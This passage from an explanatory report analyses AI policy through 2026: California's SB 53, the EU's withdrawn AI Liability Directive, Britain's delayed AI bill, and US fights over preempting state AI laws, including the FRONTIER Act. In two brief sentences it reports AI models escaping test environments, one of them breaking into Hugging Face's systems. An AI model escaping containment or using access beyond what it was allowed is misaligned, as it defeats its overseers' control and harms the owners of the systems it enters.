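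### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). There is little public evidence so far about how well it works. Developers send incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office does not have to publish its first summary until 2027.

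The safety plans are public, but most of the companies covered by the law were already publishing something similar, so a plan's existence in 2026 does not show that the law produced it. Checking whether a company follows its plan is harder still. The state has no right to see the passages a company blacks out as trade secrets, and without audits, enforcement depends largely on whistleblowers. A lawsuit by the Attorney General over a broken promise would be much better evidence that the law constrains developers.

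SB 53 has more visibly influenced other legislatures. New York passed its own safety law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois later modelled a law partly on California's. Opponents of state rules asked Congress to override them all.

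## Europe and Britain: a liability directive withdrawn and a promised AI bill

Scott Wiener got SB 1047 through both chambers of California's legislature without the governor's consent, so anyone can read the bill that Newsom vetoed. In the European Union and Britain, the executive can usually stop a proposal much earlier. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers can amend a proposal, and both must approve it. While they are still working on it, the Commission can withdraw the proposal if it gives reasons. In Britain, any member of Parliament can introduce a bill, but the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and few bills pass without its support.

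An executive with this kind of gatekeeping power may introduce no bill even when it wants a mild law. Suppose AI rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. Current law is at 2, the executive wants 4, and most legislators want 8. If the executive introduces a bill at 4, legislators may amend it to 8, which is further from what the executive wants than current law is. The executive therefore does better to introduce nothing, even though it and most legislators prefer 4 to 2. The example is hypothetical, and a British government with a large majority can defeat most amendments. Still, a missing bill does not prove that the executive opposes regulation or that companies told it not to legislate.

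### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside a reform of product liability law. Each member state would have had to write the directive's requirements into its own law. They would have applied to claims that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system, where the claimant was not suing under a contract. The purpose was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

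Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of discrimination in recruitment. Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant, and she suspects it scores women lower than men. She does not know what data the developer used or what tests it ran, and even an expert might be unable to explain her score. Under ordinary fault law, she would have to prove that the developer or the employer was careless and that this caused her rejection.

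The directive would have let a court order the companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, a category that includes recruitment software. If a company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. If the applicant showed that the developer had skipped a required check of its training data, and that this had probably affected the model's output, the court could also presume a causal link between the lapse and the output. The developer could rebut that presumption. The directive was still much milder than strict liability, because the applicant would have had to show that the output caused her loss.

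### From proposal to withdrawal

In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the Council an updated text that matched the EU's newly finished AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the directive, worried that month that it might overlap with the new product liability rules. But he thought those rules had enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead with the directive.

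On 21 January 2025 Voss set out a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026, and a six-week consultation opened on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Eight days later, the Commission's work programme for the year listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw. The Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the move a surprise.

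Members of Parliament were divided about the directive. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its official record of the proposal, states that the Internal Market Committee considered it premature and unnecessary and asked the lead committee, Legal Affairs, to propose rejecting it. Critics called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while industry representatives said it could simplify a patchwork of AI rules, as IT Pro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported. In March a Commission official told members that the final decision would come by August, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, before the full Parliament or the Council had voted on it.

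### What product liability law covers instead

The other proposal from 2022, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect in an AI system injures someone, that person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

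| | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product, even if nobody was careless | Somebody's fault |
| Main defendants | Manufacturers, and in some cases importers or sellers | Developers and companies that use AI |
| Harm covered | Death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data not used for work | Any harm that national fault law covers, which can include discrimination |
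| Help with proof | Court-ordered disclosure, and presumptions of defect and causation | Court-ordered disclosure for high-risk systems, and a presumption linking fault to the model's output |

The revised directive does not cover the rejected job applicant, because she has lost an opportunity but the software has not injured her or damaged anything she owns. She can still sue under national law, and EU rules on discrimination shift part of the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. An applicant who knows only that the software rejected her may have no such facts. The revised directive also does not cover businesses that suffer losses or people harmed by careless use of a sound AI system.

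Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Silicon Republic that the withdrawal would not change much. That is probably right for physical injuries, since claimants have to prove less under the surviving directive than they would have under the withdrawn one. If AI companies wanted to keep liability off the EU's agenda, they mostly failed, because Parliament and the Council debated liability for software and passed a law that does not require claimants to prove fault. The withdrawn directive would, however, have helped people with less tangible losses.

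### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's stated reason has some support. After more than two years, the Council had held only preliminary discussions in a working party, and one of Parliament's committees wanted to reject the proposal. But Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing, and Voss's consultation had barely started. The withdrawal made it impossible to find out whether the Commission's forecast of "no foreseeable agreement" was right.

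Many observers looked to the United States to explain the withdrawal. Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, just as the Commission was adopting its work programme. Datta and Hartmann's *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (2025) connects the two events and says the Commission "added" the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of the programme, which suggests a late decision. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have mattered, but notes that the directive's prospects were poor before the summit. An earlier draft of the list would help test the connection, because the speech cannot have been the cause if the directive was already on it.

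The Commission had also changed its priorities. At the same summit its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of a push to "cut red tape", and Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* treats the withdrawal as part of a shift towards deregulation and competitiveness. The Commission dropped 37 proposals in the programme, including a long-delayed regulation on electronic privacy. That looks more like a general clear-out than a favour to AI companies, though industry lobbying can also lead to a clear-out. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" its digital rules.

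Evidence about lobbying on this directive is much thinner. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler regulation, but that doesn't show that companies asked for this proposal to be abandoned. A company could also welcome the withdrawal without having influenced it. The American companies that spend so much on lobbying in Brussels had the means to object to the directive. A letter or meeting record in which one of them asked the Commission to drop it would be much better evidence.

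The directive was most likely withdrawn because it was already stuck and the Commission, eager to cut regulation, found it easy to give up. The new product liability rules made this easier, because the Commission could say that most injured people already had a remedy. Industry and the American government probably both encouraged the Commission's change of priorities, so it is difficult to separate their influence from European leaders' own concern about growth.

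### What Britain promised

Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). The promise concerned safety rules and did not mention liability. The government committed only to seeking legislation and set no date for introducing it.

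Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* noted that the government's briefing notes listed no AI bill. The Stack's *King's Speech* reported that the opposition Conservatives complained of a "mystery bill" that would create months of uncertainty. Work on a text apparently went ahead, since the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as drafting a bill on the risks frontier AI poses to public safety, but it seems no draft was ever published.

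In June 2025 the government put the bill off for at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted a more comprehensive law covering copyright as well as safety. The government had originally planned a narrow bill on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The broader bill was supposed to come in the next session of Parliament, which opened with another King's Speech on 13 May 2026.

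That speech announced 37 bills, none of them on AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, including AI. DLA Piper's *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) concluded that the government had decided to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors instead of a separate AI law. The fuller bill that had justified the delay in 2025 was therefore missing from the programme too.

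### A question that kept coming back

Parliament still discussed AI even though the government had left a bill out of its programme. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one member quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Andy Burnham became prime minister the same month.

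In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get far without the government's backing.

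Parliamentary committees also raised liability, which the 2024 promise had left out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It found that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, though those organizations are often less able to identify the risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law, including inadequate liability and redress, the lack of mandatory incident reports, and the lack of any power to halt a model's release. Committees can publish such recommendations without ministers' support, but they cannot turn them into government bills.

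Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a new reason for waiting. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated the law. Developers can train on material they own or license, and those who use other people's work without permission risk a lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also barely applies to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

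On 12 October the minister sounded more willing to act, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

A week later the government did propose a new power, by adding a clause on AI to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had earlier used an amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, to test whether the bill's definition of a digital service included AI models. A government that keeps a subject out of its own programme therefore still risks seeing it return as an amendment to another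 bill.

Commentators disagreed about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described it as a power to gather information after somebody lost control of an AI agent. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so it might gain from a stronger rule. Smith complained that the government had tabled the clause so late that Parliament would have only about a day to examine it. Even on the broad reading, the clause treats AI mainly as a risk to computer networks, and Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems.

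As of December 2026, Britain has no AI bill and no date for one. When the chairs of the Commons committees questioned Burnham on 30 November, he indicated that countries should first agree on common principles (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He hopes to reach that agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in November 2027. He also said governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner.

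### What held up the British bill

The records on the European directive include its text, a timetable, a committee's opinion and an official reason for withdrawal. For Britain there are only speeches and press reports, so it is harder to tell what the government excluded, let alone why. The two were also excluded at different stages, since the directive was proposed but never voted on, whereas the British government never introduced the bill it had promised.

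Birhane and colleagues mention the delayed British bill in a passage on how governments weaken AI rules, which places it in a pattern but does not show that companies caused the delay. AI companies clearly have access to ministers. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a journalist's remark that Narayan has kept his "good standing with the tech industry", and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before his committee appearance. But Burnham told the committee that some people in the AI companies had said "that intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). US Steel's executives, by contrast, never asked Gary for an ordinance. Burnham did not say what kind of intervention the people in the AI companies meant, and the companies may prefer an international statement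 of principles to a British law with penalties.

Britain's dependence on American companies is probably a stronger influence than anything they said. The Business Committee notes that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, has no legal right to see them and relies on developers' cooperation. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the institute's testing of American models had resumed after the Trump administration blocked its access. A minister who knows this has reason to avoid annoying the companies or Washington, even if neither has made a threat. City officials in Gary similarly worried that US Steel might leave. The committee, by contrast, recommended a legal power of access so that Britain would not have to depend on goodwill.

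Ministers also worry about losing access to products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith takes this as a warning about regulation, and the higher EU figure is consistent with that. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so other rules or ordinary business decisions must explain the delays there. The figures do not show how many more delays a narrow safety law would cause.

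In 2025 the government gave copyright as the reason for the delay, which is a credible explanation. The two Houses had argued at length over AI and copyright while considering a separate data bill. Any AI bill would have given members of the Lords another chance to add protection for writers and musicians. This is the risk in the numerical example, where the executive prefers no bill to an amended one. The dispute also set AI developers against another powerful industry, so the delay was not necessarily a victory for either.

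But copyright cannot explain the whole delay. In about eighteen months, ministers moved from wanting a bigger bill, to preferring sector reforms, to saying that existing law was enough, to waiting for an international agreement. Some of this reflects a change of prime minister, and the threats also changed. Still, a government that gives four reasons for the same inaction probably has another motive it mentions less often. The most obvious candidate is its focus on economic growth, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights also noted. That focus would have led ministers to listen to AI companies without much lobbying.

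The latest reason is the strongest on practical grounds, because most leading developers are in the United States and China, where a British regulator has little reach. It also gives other governments some control over Britain's agenda. The G20 includes the United States, whose president has been trying to stop American states from regulating AI. If Burnham keeps to his plan of agreeing common principles first, an American refusal could delay a British bill as effectively as a lobbying campaign in London.

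## The US Congress: the attempt to bar state AI laws

The US effort to stop states from regulating AI began as a short provision in a budget bill. Without federal preemption, a company that dislikes state rules has to block them state by state, and by the earlier calculation for fifty states, it would probably fail in at least one. If Congress preempted state AI laws, it would be pointless for any state legislature to take up the subject, and Congress could preempt them without deciding what AI developers ought to do.

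### A ban inside a budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package that contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, and the package put no federal safety rule in their place.

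Putting the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill gave its supporters two advantages. Senators can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate, but a budget bill of this type needs only a majority. House members also could not vote against the moratorium without voting against the tax cuts in the same package. The House passed the package by one vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

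The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had forced the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

### How the conflict widened

Schattschneider advised the losing side of a dispute to bring in more people, and the moratorium's opponents had many potential allies. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. The provision would have taken away these officials' own powers, so they had reason to object even if they did not care about AI. Broadband Breakfast also credits worker and consumer advocates, who argued that states would lose tools they were already using.

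The moratorium was so broad that it threatened state laws on deepfakes, children's safety and fraud, as well as any rules for frontier developers. Everyone who valued one of those laws had a reason to oppose the moratorium. A ban on state audits of frontier models would have attracted far fewer opponents, but it would also have helped most technology companies less.

Blackburn's state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws. Blackburn then withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. The industry was also divided, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued publicly against the moratorium in June.

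The 99 to 1 tally overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, it was likely to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators clearly did not want to defend it on the record, which fits Culpepper's finding that business power falls as public attention rises. The House vote is a better guide to how many senators would have let the moratorium through if nobody had noticed.

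### Pressure without a statute

Supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defence bill, another measure that Congress feels obliged to pass. This also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The administration then turned to the venues it controlled.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC is right that an order cannot repeal a statute, but a state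 may weaken its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its funding, without a court ever deciding whether it had to.

Colorado may be an example. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had urged legislators to revise the law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

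The pressure is easier to trace in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) says the bill then died in the Senate, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says Fiefia withdrew it.

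This case is better evidence of exclusion than most because it includes a bill with support, a named opponent and a dated message to a gatekeeper. A statement from the majority leader about why the bill stopped would make the evidence stronger. The letter shows the White House's influence, but it is unclear whether any company asked for it. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the proposal back.

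None of these measures gave companies the certainty of a federal statute. On 20 March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House framework covered children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI.

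### When a gatekeeper prefers a debate

A company that prefers to keep an issue out of Congress may still come to want a federal law, and formal models of legislatures explain when. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a proposer who offers voters a single text that they can only accept or reject. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay (1983) studied committees that decide whether to release a bill, knowing how the full chamber might amend it. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that the majority party's leaders hold this gatekeeping power in the US House and use it to keep off the floor bills that most of their party opposes.

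Suppose again that AI rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. A chamber's majority wants 6 and the gatekeeper wants 3, and both judge a law only by how close it is to their own number. If the gatekeeper releases a bill for open debate, the majority amends it to 6.

With current law at 2, the gatekeeper blocks every bill, as the executive did in the earlier example, because open debate would move the law further from 3.

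If states pass their own laws and raise the standard that companies must meet to 7, doing nothing leaves the gatekeeper four steps from its goal. A federal law at 6 that replaces the state laws would leave it only three steps away, so the gatekeeper opens a debate even though it expects to lose.

It does better if it can offer a text that nobody may amend. The majority is one step from the current 7 and will accept anything at least as close to 6, so the gatekeeper offers 5. (The example assumes that the majority accepts when it is indifferent.)

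| Law in force | Result if members can amend | Result with a take-it-or-leave-it text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, because the gatekeeper blocks the bill | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |

The last row shows Romer and Rosenthal's main insight, that the worse the status quo is for the majority, the more a proposer can obtain by offering an alternative. If state laws went well beyond what most members of Congress wanted, those members might accept a very mild federal law to get rid of them. Supporters of preemption like must-pass bills for the same reason. If they attach a provision to the defence bill, members who dislike the provision may have to delay the rest of the bill to reject it.

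The model simplifies by assuming that everyone knows what everyone else wants, that one scale captures all the differences between laws, and that nobody can get around the gatekeeper. But 218 House members can sign a petition to force a bill to the floor, a Senate minority can obstruct it, and the president can veto it. The gatekeeper is a committee chair or party leader, not a company, so companies benefit only if that person shares their aims or listens to them.

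The history of preemption partly fits the model. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. As state laws accumulated, members of Congress who wanted preemption offered more in return for it. But technology companies backed preemption in May 2025, before California passed SB 53, so they must have been reacting to laws they expected as well as to laws in force. The model also cannot explain Sam Altman's request for federal licensing in 2023, when states had hardly begun to regulate frontier AI.

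### From a ban to an exchange

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. For three years, the draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The audit requirement would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

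Opponents of the 2025 moratorium did not think this was a good trade. The labour federation AFL-CIO objected to any attempt to "tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax.

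The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). An AI system had escaped from its developer's test environment that week, and Rep. Obernolte's office cited the incident in its announcement to argue for the bill. In some ways the bill is stricter than SB 53. It would require outside audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

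The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The sponsors evidently meant this to cover existing state laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the kind the clause is aimed at. But a state could argue that its existing law imposes nothing new.

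Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the audit system would take years to build. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) supports the point about timing. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed auditor until a year after one with capacity became available, and the deadline for publishing safety plans and commissioning a simpler compliance audit would be at least a year after enactment. Until then, companies could be free of both the state rules and most of the federal ones.

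On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one. The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

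In the model, the gatekeeper gains nothing from a federal floor. If Congress set the floor at 6, a state at 7 would keep its law and any state below 6 would have to move up to it. A gatekeeper who wants 3 would do better to block the bill, whatever the states had done. With the revision, Trahan may therefore lose the support of companies that wanted relief from the strictest states, although she may need that support less in a Democratic House. CCIA was not among the nine organizations her office quoted praising the July version.

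### What the texts would do to lawsuits

Most of the argument over preemption concerned safety rules, but several of these texts would also affect people who want to sue.

| Text | State laws affected | Suits by injured people |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | No enforcement of liability rules that single out AI. General law survives if it treats comparable technology the same way. |
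| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | AI laws that the task force challenges in court | No direct change to general negligence or product law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that conflict with a future national standard | Depends on the bill that Congress writes |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Depends on its preemption section | New federal right to sue |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically about building models, for three years | General negligence law probably survives. Licensed auditors get a liability shield. |
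| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas, with no expiry date | General negligence law probably survives. Licensed auditors get a liability shield. |
| November revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Unsettled until Trahan releases the full text |

Blackburn's draft gives liability the most attention. The contents list published by Sen. Blackburn's office includes sections on the liability of developers and of companies that deploy AI, on unconscionable limits to liability, and on a federal cause of action (a right to sue under federal law). The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, also treats AI harm as a matter of liability. Blackburn's draft also includes preemption, so its value to injured people would depend on whether the federal claim added to their state claims or replaced them.

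The FRONTIER Act would not let injured people sue developers for violating it. Only the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, could seek its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill preserves "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers. Tort law, which covers negligence and defective products, fits that description, though the bill does not mention it.

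A developer might still use the wording to contest a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word "requirements" in a law on medical devices included duties that arise from lawsuits. An AI developer sued for negligence for failing to commission an outside audit could claim that the suit imposes a state "requirement" about audits. The exception for general law is a good answer to that claim, but Congress could avoid the dispute by naming tort law in the text.

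State laws that create liability specifically for AI might also survive if they stay outside the three areas. Under the July text, California probably could not require the annual audits in SB 1047, but it might be able to revive that bill's damages for catastrophes. The most realistic preemption companies could have hoped for in 2026 would therefore have protected them more from safety rules than from lawsuits. This fits the earlier prediction that a liability shield is harder to get than a block.

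The bill would shield auditors from most liability. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, injured people could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor who had followed the bill's requirements and the federal rules and guidelines could not be liable at all. *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) contains nearly the same clause, so it survived the seven weeks of revision. The clause has a practical justification, since few firms would accept audit work that exposed them to a billion-dollar judgment. But it would also leave a careless auditor with little to fear except losing its licence.

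### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state. It cannot easily build a separate version for California, so the strictest large state can set the rule for people who had no vote there. Keith reports that Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The federal government also has intelligence and technical staff that a state office would struggle to match.

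CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in the same debate that state requirements can conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict them from collecting or storing the information needed to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently. Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small businesses most, and some might withdraw from the states where those costs are highest.

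These are good reasons for a federal law, but they do not settle how much state law it should replace. EPIC's Alan Butler argued that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal duties. Companies would then mostly follow one strict standard. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states need to respond to new risks while Congress is slow.

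The size of the problem is also in dispute. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The count of 1,134 state bills exaggerates the burden on frontier developers, since fewer than one in eight became law and many AI bills don't concern training models. States have also tended to copy one another on frontier safety. Utah's HB 286, for example, used the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53.

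The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that protect minors, so it would leave most of the patchwork in place, including the conflicting age-verification rules that Schruers described. A federal law broad enough to remove those conflicts would have to override the same kinds of state law that led to the moratorium's defeat.

### Who will handle AI in the next Congress

Even a bill with wide support can stall when too many committees have jurisdiction over it. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each chair independently had a one-in-ten chance of holding it back, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one would. The sponsors instead split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the Science Committee approved eleven of them in July, but that none had reached the House floor by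 mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

The Speaker sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. That month Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill" come to the floor. He also said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, company opposition does little to explain the delay in those parts of the bill, though the dispute over preemption may have held them up.

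Some members want a committee dedicated to AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House. By November, some Democrats in line to lead committees were campaigning against such a panel because it would take subjects away from their committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not settled whether to create an AI committee or what to do about preemption.

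These committee leaders would have reason to defend their jurisdiction even if no AI company existed, so the dispute is a good example of the mobilization of bias. The outcome could still matter to companies. With a single committee, a bill would not have to get past several chairs, but the remaining chair would control the whole subject, and companies would know whom to lobby. Keeping the present system would preserve more routes for liability, since the Judiciary committees can take up a right to sue while the Commerce committees argue over audits.

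More than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to appoint only chairs who would reject preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) predicts that Maria Cantwell will lead the Senate Commerce Committee and Sheldon Whitehouse will lead Judiciary. Cantwell worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium in 2025. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is in line to chair the House Science Committee and has named AI as a priority.

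If these chairs want roughly what the majority wants, they will have little reason to block an AI bill. The president would then be the most important gatekeeper, as Newsom was in California. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

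## Chatbot harm lawsuits: liability questions in court and in Congress

If Congress does nothing about AI, developers stay free of federal safety rules, but injured people can still sue them under state tort law, which judges mostly developed before AI existed. They do not need a committee chair's permission to sue. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children.

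### What a claimant has to prove

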